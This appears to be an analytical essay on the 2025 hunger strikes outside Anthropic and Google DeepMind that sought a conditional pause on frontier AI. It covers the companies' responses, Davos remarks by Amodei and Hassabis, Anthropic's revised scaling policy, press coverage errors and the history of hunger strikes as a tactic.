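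Gan describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China. Each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centers. Companies could train models only in audited facilities. For a pause within the United States, the group's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use all their compute for inference, which means running existing models, so that none is left for training new ones. The pause would cover models that companies use only internally, which a promise about releases would not.

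These schemes have limits. Companies do harmless and dangerous work on the same chips, and inspectors would struggle to tell the two kinds of work apart, as a researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, acknowledged in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* An experiment meant to make a model safer might also teach a company how to make it more capable. Researchers can also find more efficient training methods during a pause, so a number of chips that was safe at the start could later be enough to train a much stronger model. Companies are unlikely to open their data centers to rivals. They might admit independent auditors, but only governments could force them to.

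### From London to the marches

After Hassabis gave an encouraging answer at Davos, Stop the AI Race reworded the request and put it to three other chief executives. The table compares Trazzi's London statement, the Stop the AI Race invitation to the march in March, and the demand at a later march in July, as recorded in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026).

| Date | Who must promise | What they must promise | Condition |
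|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Hassabis | DeepMind will halt frontier development | "if all the other major AI companies agree to do so" |
| March 2026 | Amodei, Altman and Musk | To pause frontier development | "if every other lab does the same" |
| July 2026 | The head of every major lab | To pause frontier development | "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same" |

The change from "agree" to "does" has a drawback. Under the London wording, everyone stops once everyone has agreed to. Under the later wording, each company could promise to pause once its rivals have paused, and all of them could keep that promise without anyone stopping. A common starting date would solve this, but none of the three versions has one. The advantage of the later wording is that a rival's announcement alone is not enough to trigger the pause.

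The word "credibly" makes that advantage explicit, but the demand does not define what counts as credible. Stop the AI Race wants independent auditors but does not specify who would appoint them or what they could inspect. A company that wanted to avoid pausing could claim that a rival's pause was not credible.

"Every other major lab" is also vague. The March invitation says "every other lab" in one place and "every other major AI company in the world" in another. Taken literally, the first phrase would let any small startup prevent the pause. Even if only major labs count, one refusal would free the others from their promise. Leaving companies out is risky too, because those just behind the leaders could soon overtake them. A commenter on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 proposal for a pledge by individual researchers, estimated that the companies they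 considered untrustworthy were only two to five months behind.

That proposal shows what a more exact demand might look like. For a fixed number of months, researchers would stop work on making AI more capable if enough of their peers at every frontier lab also signed. It names seven labs, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, but leaves the number of signatures and months open. The 2023 open letter was more exact still because it set both a threshold and a minimum length, which the conditional pause lacks. The conditional pause also doesn't specify whether companies that are behind could catch up with the leader, or what would have to happen before work could resume.

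A short demand is easier to put on a sign, and an executive can't reject it over a technical detail. Its vagueness matters less while the aim is to get a public statement, but it would matter a great deal if anyone tried to carry that statement out.

The March invitation argued that the companies had already partly committed to a conditional pause. It pointed out that OpenAI's charter includes a promise to stop competing if another lab is closer to AGI. That is quite different from a conditional pause, since the other lab would carry on. The invitation also complained that in February Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous. Dropping that commitment is a reason to ask Anthropic for a new one, though it also casts doubt on how long a voluntary promise would last.

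The novelist Robin Sloan's account suggests that the demand attracted people who might otherwise have stayed away. Sloan joined the march from OpenAI to Anthropic on July 11, 2026, and wrote that he would not have gone to a protest against AI in general. He was impressed that the protesters had an actual objective that the companies could conceivably meet. He had been working with the technology for ten years and did not want to outlaw language models, but he did want a pause in frontier development so that people could make sense of the models they already had. One sympathetic writer's account can't show how most marchers felt, but Reichstadter's demand seems very unlikely to have attracted Sloan in the same way.

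Sloan also thought that Anthropic had come close to accepting the demand. He quoted a post from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, which said that Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Sloan saw this as the spirit of the protesters' demand, "encumbered by a few extra clauses". But one of those clauses made the pause depend on verification systems that did not yet exist, and by Trazzi's standard, a company that "expects" to pause has not committed to pausing.

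## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their staff responded

Guido Reichstadter left his letter to Dario Amodei with the security guard in the lobby of Anthropic's building, according to The San Francisco Standard. There is no public record of Amodei replying, or of Demis Hassabis replying to the letter he received from the London protest.

Neither company immediately answered reporters' requests for comment in early September 2025, according to *Hunger strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind push for coordinated pause*, a Particle News digest of the first coverage. DeepMind's communications director did issue a general statement about safety, contrary to accounts that the company said nothing. The statement did not address Michaël Trazzi's request that DeepMind promise to halt if its rivals agreed to do the same.

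Saying little was probably the safer choice for both companies. Meeting with Reichstadter might have encouraged others to fast for the same reason, and any written reply would have become news. Silence would have looked much worse if one of the fasters had died outside the building, but none did.

### What the strikers heard from employees

The evidence about employees' reactions comes from the protesters and people who followed them. During his fast, Trazzi wrote online that all kinds of people on the street were supporting him, including employees of Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Sony. Someone who read his posts on X reported that he had talked with two sympathetic DeepMind employees and with David Silver, one of the company's best-known researchers, who was "vaguely sympathetic". This is a secondhand report of Trazzi's impression of the conversation, which Silver might have described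 differently.

In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, the post announcing his documentary, Trazzi wrote that the protest "received internal support from employees at DeepMind", but he did not say how many employees supported it or how.

The person who relayed the conversations had been skeptical of the fasts but thought somewhat better of Trazzi's after hearing about the conversations. Mikhail Samin, the campaigner who had criticized Trazzi's demand, was less impressed. He said that some people at DeepMind already thought catastrophe was more likely than Eliezer Yudkowsky did, and Yudkowsky is among the most pessimistic writers on AI. Samin thought such people would naturally sympathize with a hunger striker but doubted that they would change their work, though he could imagine the fast prompting them to talk to colleagues.

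Samin is probably right about most of them. These conversations all took place in London, whereas Reichstadter had placed his hopes in Anthropic's staff in San Francisco.

One of Trazzi's supporters argued that only one chief executive had to respond, because the others would then look bad for staying silent. Samin doubted this, but he conceded that a reply from Hassabis might lead a journalist to ask Amodei the same question. Four months later, journalists asked both Hassabis and Amodei about slowing AI development at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos.

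### Davos, January 2026

Amodei and Hassabis appeared together in a session called "The Day After AGI", moderated by Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, which was made with speech recognition software, Hassabis thought AGI might be five to ten years away and said that "maybe it would be good to have a bit of a slightly slower pace", to give society time to get it right. He added that this would require some coordination.

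Amodei thought AI might be better than people at everything within one or two years. He told Hassabis, "I prefer your timelines," and a little later asked, rhetorically, why the companies couldn't slow down to match them.

"Well, you could just slow down," said Minton Beddoes.

Amodei said they couldn't slow down, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce. He proposed stopping sales of advanced chips to China. He said this would leave "competition between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out".

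This was close to the explanation Reichstadter had asked for, though Amodei gave it to a magazine editor in Switzerland. Its strength depends on how far behind China was. Hassabis told Bloomberg the same week that the leading Chinese companies were perhaps only six months behind. If so, the American companies could have slowed down by a few months without losing their lead, but moving from Amodei's timeline to Hassabis's would have meant a delay of years.

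In its invitation to the March 2026 march, Stop The AI Race wrote that Amodei had said he'd "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were in the race. The transcript has "work out", so the organizers should not have used quotation marks, but their version conveys his confidence accurately. It leaves out that he wanted to get China out of the race by denying it chips. Euronews (2026) instead reported his condition as adversaries slowing down, which makes the remark sound more like support for a joint pause than it was. Amodei never specified what he and Hassabis would work out. It might have been a slower pace or a shared safety standard, and the two could not have agreed to anything on behalf of OpenAI, xAI or Meta.

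At the end of the session, Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should perhaps hope AGI took longer. One of the two men replied, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." "Well, you guys could do something about that," Minton Beddoes told them. The World Economic Forum's transcript attributes the reply to Hassabis, while Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* attributes it to Amodei. Transcription software may have mislabeled the speaker, but the discrepancy matters little because both men had already said they would like more time.

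Hassabis went further in a separate interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a summary, dates the interview to January 20. Asked whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined in, he answered, "I think so," according to Transformer.

In the same interview, Hassabis proposed an international institution for the last steps toward AGI. He wanted to model it on CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments run together, and to include philosophers, social scientists and economists. He conceded that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". If that failed, he hoped the heads of the AI laboratories could cooperate, and said he was on pretty good terms with nearly all of them.

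### Did Hassabis give Trazzi what he wanted?

Trazzi had asked Hassabis to say what DeepMind would do, while Chang asked what Hassabis himself would advocate. Hassabis could keep his word to Chang by arguing for a pause inside Alphabet, even if he lost the argument and DeepMind went on building frontier models.

Trazzi's condition also differed from Chang's. His required the agreement of the other major AI companies, while hers required that of every company and every country, so Hassabis's answer would no longer apply if a single government stayed out. His answer, "I think so", is also a hedged personal opinion, which by Trazzi's own standard is not a commitment.

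Still, Hassabis's remark went much further than DeepMind's statement in September. The head of a leading laboratory had publicly accepted the idea of a worldwide pause, and the campaign could now ask his rivals whether they agreed. The organizers fairly wrote that Hassabis had said he'd be "open to a conditional pause". But their next sentence called this the main request of the London protest, which could easily lead readers to conclude that DeepMind had granted it.

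It is harder to show that the fast influenced his answer, because Hassabis had been saying similar things for years. In March 2022 Hannah Fry, the presenter of DeepMind's podcast, asked him whether the company had a responsibility to pause at any point. "Potentially," he said. He added that he had always imagined that as AI approached human level, the best thing might be to stop pushing its performance and analyze the systems in minute detail. He wanted the world's best scientists and mathematicians to help, much as in his idea of a CERN for AI.

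Hassabis had also set this condition before. He refused to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and later told a biographer that the whole world would have to pause, including China, and asked who would have monitored it. He also worried that a pause could make things worse, which his three-word answer to Chang did not address. He thought chips would keep improving during a ten-year moratorium, and that by the end a teenager in a garage might have as much computing power as a data center. He preferred a race among a few companies whose leaders knew each other.

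So the fast probably did not change Hassabis's mind. It might have made a journalist more likely to ask the question, since Trazzi had spent September telling reporters about a conditional pause, but there is no public evidence that Chang got the question from him. Transformer reported the answer without mentioning the hunger strikes. It also noted that Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, had suggested at Davos that AI's rollout might need to slow down to prevent civil unrest. People were discussing a slowdown that week, and the campaign was at most one reason why.

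### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, a month after Davos, Anthropic gave up a promise it had made in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The promise came closer to Reichstadter's demand than anything Hassabis had said. Under the policy, the safeguards Anthropic had to have in place depended on what a model could do. For example, a model able to help someone make biological weapons would require stronger protection against misuse and theft.

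Anthropic originally committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew its safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. The commitment fell well short of the immediate halt that Reichstadter wanted, but it applied regardless of what rivals were doing.

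Version 3.0 of the policy removed it. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in a post published the same day, including that the company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests did not prove that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in.

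Anthropic also blamed politics. It had hoped that governments would be coordinating safeguards by the time the most demanding ones became necessary, but it said the US government had moved slowly and was putting competitiveness first. A company might be unable to provide some of those safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

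The main argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

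The difficulty of measuring danger seems to me a weak reason for dropping a promise to pause, since a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has grounds for more caution. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in such cases. The argument about competitors is better, but it was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The difference was that the company no longer expected others to follow soon. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced on, had not yet arisen when it withdrew the promise.

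Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* linked the decision to recent remarks by Amodei and Hassabis that no company could slow down alone. It quoted an executive who told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi thought Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but he credited it for admitting this. He wrote that breaking the promise officially was better than breaking it silently later. Anthropic published the new policy with a long public explanation, so the march organizers were wrong to say it had "quietly dropped" the commitment.

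The organizers' invitation also did not mention what had replaced the old promise. An appendix to the new policy lists commitments for models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, and these depend on Anthropic's competitors. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. The appendix does not promise a delay in a close race against a careless rival, which the protesters thought was already happening.

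If every other company paused, Anthropic would probably be in the lead, and would have to delay until it could argue that its next model was safe. It could then start again while the others remained stopped. A conditional pause would not allow this, however confident Anthropic was in its own safety work.

Even so, the appendix gave the marchers an argument for a conditional pause. Anthropic had accepted that its commitments could depend on what competitors did, and its stated reason for not stopping was that others would carry on. That reason is hard to use against a pause that would require competitors to stop too.

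### OpenAI's charter

The march organizers summarized OpenAI's promise as one "to stop competing if another lab is closer to AGI", leaving out most of the conditions. In its charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and help it only if that project was "value-aligned, safety-conscious" and got close to AGI first.

Besides being ahead, the other project must be near AGI, and it must share OpenAI's values and care about safety, presumably in OpenAI's judgment. OpenAI said it would settle the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

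The charter's wording is narrower than the organizers' paraphrase, but it could have supported a more pointed question. Amodei had just said at Davos that AI might outdo people at everything within one or two years. If Sam Altman believed that forecast about Anthropic, and considered Anthropic careful enough, the charter would have obliged OpenAI to stop competing with Anthropic and help it. The organizers could have asked Altman which of those two conditions he denied, though he could easily have replied that OpenAI was at least as close to AGI itself.

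The charter also contains an argument against pausing. OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI turned out, and that advocating for safety and good policy would not be enough. The promise to step aside was still in the charter at the time of the march, but OpenAI left it out of the new principles it published in April, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

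## How the press covered the fasts

Replying to *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter doubted that Guido Reichstadter's fast would work. The commenter wrote that a hunger strike works either by coercing someone or by attracting public attention, and that this one clearly couldn't coerce Anthropic. Public attention also seemed highly unlikely to the commenter, because AI safety was not about to become a big public issue and Anthropic was not even the most famous company involved. The fast did not coerce Anthropic, but it got more press coverage than the commenter expected.

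### Who covered them

Futurism, a technology news site, covered Reichstadter's hunger strike early. Wilkins's *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters* drew on the statement Reichstadter had posted online. Wilkins then interviewed him for a second article on day nine. Business Insider ran a news story about Reichstadter and Michaël Trazzi at the end of Reichstadter's first week. It also published *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), an essay in Trazzi's voice based on a conversation with him.

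Hayden Field wrote an article for The Verge, which a news aggregator lists under the title *Protester's Hunger Strike Against AGI Development at Anthropic Headquarters*. In Britain, Matthew Field wrote about the fasts for The Telegraph, and Murrell (2025) quotes a long passage from his article in *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley*. Trazzi also cites Sky News, and the culture magazine Dazed ran a piece.

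| Writer and outlet | When | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Wilkins, Futurism | Days 3 and 9 of Reichstadter's fast | Two short articles, the second with an interview |
| Business Insider | About September 8, 2025 | A news story of just under 700 words, and Trazzi's essay of about half that length |
| SFGATE, excerpted by Briefly | About September 9 | A news story that opens with Reichstadter on day eight |
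| The San Francisco Standard | About September 14 | A profile with photographs and a video call to London |
| Zhou, The Epoch Times | September 15 | An interview, mostly about the dangers of AI |
| Hayden Field, The Verge | After Trazzi stopped on September 11 | A longer feature |
| Matthew Field, The Telegraph | By October 6 | A news story about both protests |
| Morgan, UnHerd | February 23, 2026 | A long profile of Reichstadter and Stop AI |

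None of these outlets is among the largest American newspapers or television networks. Morgan lists Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge "among others", and Trazzi lists The Verge, The Telegraph and "even SkyNews". Trazzi would surely have mentioned *The New York Times* or CNN if either had covered the London protest by January 2026, so their absence is decent evidence that they hadn't, though neither Morgan nor Trazzi claims to list all the coverage. The Associated Press had video of the London protest from September 20, which its subscribers could have used.

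Hunger strikes can get much less attention than this. Jailed activists from Palestine Action, a British protest group, began refusing food on October 20, 2025, in what became the country's largest hunger strike since the Irish republican ones of 1980 and 1981. According to *The UK media's silence on the Palestine Action activists' hunger strikes* (2025), a search of a newspaper archive found only 12 mentions in mainstream British newspapers in just over seven weeks. The comparison is rough, because much of the coverage of the AI fasts came from American websites. It probably helped Reichstadter and Trazzi that anyone could walk up and photograph them, whereas reporters can't easily visit a prisoner.

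### Argument and ordeal

Business Insider gave the strikers' demands far more space than the fasting itself. Roughly 200 words of its news story covered what the two men wanted and why. About 55 covered what Reichstadter was consuming, his earlier fast and how he was doing ("feeling good"). Trazzi wrote even less about the physical side of fasting in his essay, mentioning his hunger strike but not how he felt. He wrote instead about self-improving AI, which he thought more likely than not to arrive before 2030. His only comment on the purpose of fasting was that people's actions didn't match the gravity of what they were talking about.

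The essay also helped spread the weaker version of Trazzi's demand, which covers only the release of frontier models. Trazzi used similar words in his interview for the news story, and websites that rewrote the story repeated them. The Standard correctly reported the demand as a halt to development.

The Standard focused more on the people. Its reporters watched Reichstadter coach Denys Sheremet on nutrition over FaceTime, and its photographer took a picture of Reichstadter updating the number of days on his sign. Reichstadter's three demands of Anthropic appear in a single sentence near the end. SFGATE's story also opened with his physical state, under a headline that contrasted his hunger with the company's $183 billion valuation. But it also reported his fear, which most of the coverage left out, that AI might gradually displace people from governments and other institutions and use up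 resources they need to survive, even without a sudden attack by a machine.

The Telegraph's headline was "Anti-AI Doom Prophets Launch Hunger Strike Outside Google". "Prophets" suggests that the strikers were preaching a faith, so someone who read only the headline might assume they had no argument. Matthew Field is fairer to them in the passage Murrell quotes, where he points out that Hassabis and Sam Altman had signed the 2023 warning about extinction, and that AI leaders had encouraged such fears while investing hundreds of billions in new models. Murrell wrote that "experts are skeptical" of the idea that AI would wipe people out, without naming any, and suggested that job losses, surveillance and deepfakes might be better reasons to protest.

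Wilkins's first article raised a more specific objection. It reported that policy and technology scholars thought AGI was probably decades away, if it ever came, and that companies talked up a race toward it to keep investors interested, scare regulators and win military contracts. If so, Reichstadter was helping to advertise the companies he opposed. But a company can exaggerate to raise money and still be building something dangerous. The forecast also looks less plausible now. By June 2026, Anthropic was saying that Claude could run a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026).

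Wilkins gave much of the rest of that article to Kim Crawley, founder of a separate group, StopGenAI, who accused technology billionaires of wanting to stop paying people to think. Someone could share that complaint about wages and power without believing that AI might cause extinction. In the second article, Wilkins, having spoken to Reichstadter, let him make his own case and left out Crawley and the scholars.

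### How old was Reichstadter, and did he run Stop AI?

Accounts of the fast have given Reichstadter's age as 31, 45 and 56. He was 45, the age reported by Business Insider, The Standard and Zhou, who all interviewed him. Articles from other years agree. Dawson, in *Father atop a DC bridge to protest Supreme Court*, gave his age as 42 in June 2022, and The Washington Times (2026) gave it as 45 on May 6, 2026. Both can be right only if his birthday falls in May or June, which makes him 45 in September 2025.

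The reported age of 31 is implausible. According to Briefly's summary of the SFGATE story, Reichstadter first learned about the risks of AGI around 2000, while studying math and physics. If he was 31 in 2025, he would have been about six at the time. The age of 56 is less implausible, but it conflicts with every interview. It appears in Eulerpool's *Dramatic Hunger Strike Against Uncontrolled AI Development* (2025), apparently a rewrite of a story from Decrypt, a cryptocurrency news site.

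Reports of his role at Stop AI misled readers more subtly. Business Insider called him "the founder of Stop AI" and described the group's aims. He was a co-founder, but the story didn't mention that he was no longer a member. Wilkins went further and wrongly stated that he was fasting as part of the group. The mistake was understandable, since Futurism credited the photograph in its second article partly to Stop AI. These reports made one man's decision look like an organization's campaign. Morgan and Goldman cleared this up only in 2026, long after the fast had ended.

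The conflicting start dates mostly come from different ways of counting. The Verge counted from Reichstadter's last dinner on August 31, and The Standard from the next day. SFGATE called Tuesday, September 9, his eighth day, which implies a start on September 2. The same problem affects the total number of days. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) says Reichstadter fasted for 30 days but links to an article with "31 days without food" in its web address. Counting August 31 as the first day would give 31.

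### How rewrites changed the story

Many websites covered the fasts without talking to anyone involved. They mostly reworked Business Insider's story and repeated its errors and omissions. midian182 on TechSpot, The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development* and Landes, in *Protesters Target Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Literally Starving Themselves*, all say that Reichstadter founded Stop AI without mentioning that he had left. The Hans India gave the length of his 2022 climate fast as 15 days, as Business Insider did, while The Standard gave it as 14.

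Reichstadter left his letter to Dario Amodei with the security guard in the lobby, but Business Insider reported that he delivered it "to Amodei's desk". The Hans India wrote that he "hand-delivered a letter to Amodei", and Landes also wrote that he gave it to the chief executive personally. Anyone who believed these accounts would think that Reichstadter had already met Amodei, when he was fasting to get a meeting with him.

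Landes's article, on a site that says it uses AI to help shape its content, added its own mistakes. It reported that both men were in their second week without food, although Trazzi stopped after seven days. It called the fasts "water-only" and then listed the electrolytes and vitamins the men were taking. It also described "skeletal protesters" outside gleaming corporate campuses, whereas a reader of the TechSpot article had seen a photograph from the first day of a fast and mocked a "kid grinning" behind his sign.

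Landes probably drew on TechSpot as well as Business Insider. Landes's article gives an early count of more than 1,100 signatories to the 2023 open letter. Business Insider's story doesn't mention the letter, but midian182 had added it to the TechSpot story with the same figure.

Eulerpool's text is garbled in places. In one passage, Reichstadter accuses Anthropic of endangering "the people it unwittingly supplies". The article has just described couriers bringing food to the building, so his point was presumably that they were unwittingly supplying a company that endangered them.

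These copies made the fasts look more widely reported than they were, and their agreement is little evidence that they are right. Three websites repeating Business Insider's claim about Stop AI count as only one source. Reichstadter's age, 45, is much better supported because reporters from several outlets spoke to him separately.

Copying caused a similar problem a year later, when Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic. On November 27, 2026, TechSpot said that Callender was entering the third day, while Davis said it was the fifth. Davis was right, since Callender had begun posting daily updates on November 23 and *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported the tenth day on December 2. TechSpot had based its headline on an update that was two days old.

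### Trazzi's documentary

On January 8, 2026, Trazzi announced a 22-minute documentary about the protest. The film let him choose what to emphasize in the strikers' case instead of leaving that to reporters, but it also meant he was judging the results of his own protest.

Trazzi presented the film as an answer to Mikhail Samin, who had criticized the fasts. During the protest, Trazzi had told Samin he was "pretty confident" that the DeepMind fast would do more good than harm, and offered to discuss it later in the year. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, the post announcing the film, he wrote that the film was his best explanation of why he had fasted and "the main impact we had". He added that he couldn't fit in much of what had happened, and referred readers to a thread on X.

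The post mentions press coverage and support from DeepMind employees as results. Only the coverage is easy to confirm. He does not claim in the post that DeepMind changed a policy or delayed a model. Hassabis's remark to Bloomberg about a pause came 12 days after the film's release.

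## Whether a hunger strike was the right tactic

Mikhail Samin shared the strikers' fear that AI could kill everyone and admired their courage, but he wished they hadn't started. During the London fast, he wrote that a hunger strike can be very powerful if it has a just demand, a target that would either give in or look like a villain for refusing, a wise strategy and a group of supporters. He thought these fasts fell short, arguing that a few outsiders could not realistically get an AI company to meet such demands by starving, and that the American press rarely covers hunger strikes widely.

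Samin also thought coverage might do harm, because people who don't already believe AI is worth starving over won't learn why from watching a hunger strike. He wanted the public to hear that scientists think AI might kill everyone, along with their reasons, whereas people who see a hunger strike mainly learn that somebody is very frightened. He had talked to Guido Reichstadter before the San Francisco fast and came away thinking that Reichstadter was doing it because it felt like the proper thing to do, which Samin called "vibe-protesting".

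Michaël Trazzi answered that most of this applied to Reichstadter but not to the London strike, and Samin agreed. Trazzi said he had never portrayed Demis Hassabis as a villain. He was asking for a public statement that he thought a company like DeepMind would be willing to make. Business Insider had already run two pieces, and he had given three interviews in the previous 24 hours. He also saw his fast as "helping an ally", because he had started it partly to support Reichstadter.

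Samin replied that a hunger strike is a poor tool for anyone who doesn't want to make the target look villainous for refusing. He was more open on press coverage, and said he would change his mind somewhat if a story with a good message went viral in the United States. No such story seems to have gone viral there.

Trazzi's modest demand was easier for Hassabis to accept, but also less shameful to refuse. Few people would think badly of an executive for not promising something that would probably never take effect. The London fast therefore had a reasonable demand and some supporters, but it was weak on the condition Samin cared about most. Reichstadter had the opposite problem. A company that kept doing work that might kill everyone would look villainous to anyone who believed in the danger, but it was never going to close its main business because one man was fasting.

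### The threat of dying

Someone who talked to Trazzi before he began raised a harder objection, arguing that DeepMind should ignore him if he wasn't willing to die and should still ignore him if he did die. His death would also deprive the world of someone who could have done more good alive. The critic didn't expect him to starve himself to the point of serious harm, and thought this made the threat empty. The person who had joined Trazzi, presumably Denys Sheremet, had talked of fasting for one to three weeks, which the critic said was clearly not a threat to starve to death.

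A hunger strike's chance of success depends heavily on its demand. A company that considers only its own interests will concede if the damage it would suffer from a death outside its door, multiplied by the probability that the striker will die, is greater than the damage from conceding. If it puts that probability at 5 percent, a death must be more than 20 times as damaging to the company as conceding. Ending frontier development would have lost Anthropic most of its business, so the threat of a death had almost no chance of working. A conditional promise would have hurt DeepMind much less, and even a small chance of a death might have been enough.

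But conceding can invite more fasts. An Australian immigration minister justified force-feeding an asylum seeker by saying that giving in would lead hundreds or thousands of others to go on hunger strike.

Past hunger strikes suggest that a striker's threat can work even if the striker will probably back down. The sociologist Michael Biggs estimates in *Hunger Strikes by Suffragettes and Irish Republicans, 1909-1923* that at least 10,000 Irish republicans went on hunger strike in that period, of whom six died. In the vast majority of cases, either the prisoner or the government gave way. According to Century Ireland, the most aggressive prisoners in early 1920 judged the risk of death low enough to make a strike worthwhile, and their strike that April succeeded.

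That August, sixty prisoners in Cork began a hunger strike. Connell recounts in *History Ireland* that this time the British government chose to risk their deaths rather than give way. Its earlier concessions had hardened its attitude.

A hunger striker can therefore gain something by bluffing if the target can't tell whether the threat is real. Trazzi did little to keep DeepMind unsure, because his public assurances about his health, though sensible, gave the company little to fear. Reichstadter set no end date, so his intentions were harder to judge.

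One commenter said the math was trivial and a person should be willing to die to reduce the risk of human extinction by even a small percentage. Samin said he too would give his life for a small chance of preventing catastrophe. But he thought most people who believe they face this choice are mistaken, and a hunger striker should assume their calculation is wrong if others with the same values think so. Another commenter thought there had been enough useless martyrs to justify a firm rule against dying for a cause.

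Samin was right about this. The calculation compares the certain loss of a person's life and future work with how much their death outside an AI company would reduce the risk, and nobody had an estimate of that reduction. A death might even have increased the risk by making everyone who worried about AI look unstable.

### Fasting as a signal

Most of the fasts' defenders didn't think the fasts had to frighten a company. One wanted the public to consider the risk of extinction worth discussing. Even the critic who had talked to Trazzi thought the fasts were worthwhile on balance, because attention was roughly what the movement needed, as long as it was generally favorable and the protesters weren't lying or breaking the law. Samin said attention was a bad goal, because people also pay attention to luddites and crackpots.

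In *When Costs are Benefits*, Biggs (2014) contrasts hunger strikes and similar protests, which he calls communicative suffering, with labor strikes. Workers on strike lose wages to hurt their employer, and would gladly let a wealthy socialist replace those wages. In communicative suffering, the suffering is part of the message, so a hunger striker who ate in secret would have no message left.

Whether observers understand the message depends on what they already believe. According to Biggs, people are more likely to see a voluntary sacrifice if they identify with the protester or think the cause is legitimate. Others may suspect the hunger striker of secretly eating, or even decide that someone who dies for a cause was deranged. This was a serious difficulty in 2025, because many people had never considered whether AI could cause extinction, and those most likely to see Reichstadter's fast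 as a sacrifice already agreed with him.

A fast is also much better evidence that someone is sincere than that they are right. Sincerity mattered here because some skeptics think AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Reichstadter had no product to sell, and he was unlikely to go without food for 30 days to promote someone else's. But Futurism had reported on the third day of his fast the view that AGI was probably decades away, and the fast gave no reason to reject that view.

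Trazzi also hoped to recruit others, and the critic who had talked to him conceded that this seemed to be working. Trazzi said he would not have been outside DeepMind without Reichstadter's example, and Sheremet then joined Trazzi. Another person who shared the critic's initial doubts called recruiting a weak defense. This person argued that new fasters who were also unwilling to die would have no more leverage than Trazzi, and that if they were willing, he would have drawn them into a greater risk than he was taking.

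Todd Andrews, who joined the Irish hunger strike of April 1920, later wrote that it was an error to think that hunger strikers took part voluntarily, because the pressure to show solidarity with comrades was so strong "as to amount to an order". There is no sign that anyone pressured Sheremet, and the AI fasters were free to go home. But one reader of the Effective Altruism Forum was worried enough about imitation to report a post about Reichstadter to the moderators.

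Another reader there thought people were too quick to call hunger strikes useless. This reader had reviewed research on large nonviolent protests and was about 90 percent confident that such protests work, but thought hunger strikes were too different for the finding to apply to them. Separate research on hunger strikes is, at first sight, much more encouraging than Samin's view.

### A century of hunger strikes

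Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm (2008), in *Starving for change*, studied hunger strikes from 1906 to 2004, using reports in *The New York Times*, *The Economist* and the news digest Keesing's. They found that the strikes were typically small, brief and relatively successful against governments, and that the tactic appealed to people with little power and few other political opportunities. About 76 percent of all the strikes had a positive outcome, compared with 49 percent of prison strikes, which made up 32 percent of the total. If these percentages cover the same set of strikes, the rate outside prison was about 88 percent.

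That would be a very high success rate for any form of protest, and it is probably inflated. Newspapers are more likely to report a hunger strike when the target is under pressure or the striker is close to death. Strikes that end quietly after a few days tend to go unreported and so are missing from the data. The AI fasts might have been left out too, since *The New York Times* does not seem to have covered them. Someone deciding whether to fast needs to know how often all hunger strikes succeed, including those that get no coverage, and a count of reported strikes doesn't measure that.

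Researchers disagree about where most hunger strikes happen. *Between Sympathy, Fascination, and Powerlessness*, a study of health workers who monitored a hunger strike by undocumented migrants, reports that only 30 percent take place outside custody. In the data that Scanlan and colleagues used, 68 percent took place outside prison. Some of the difference may come from immigration detention, which is custody but not always prison.

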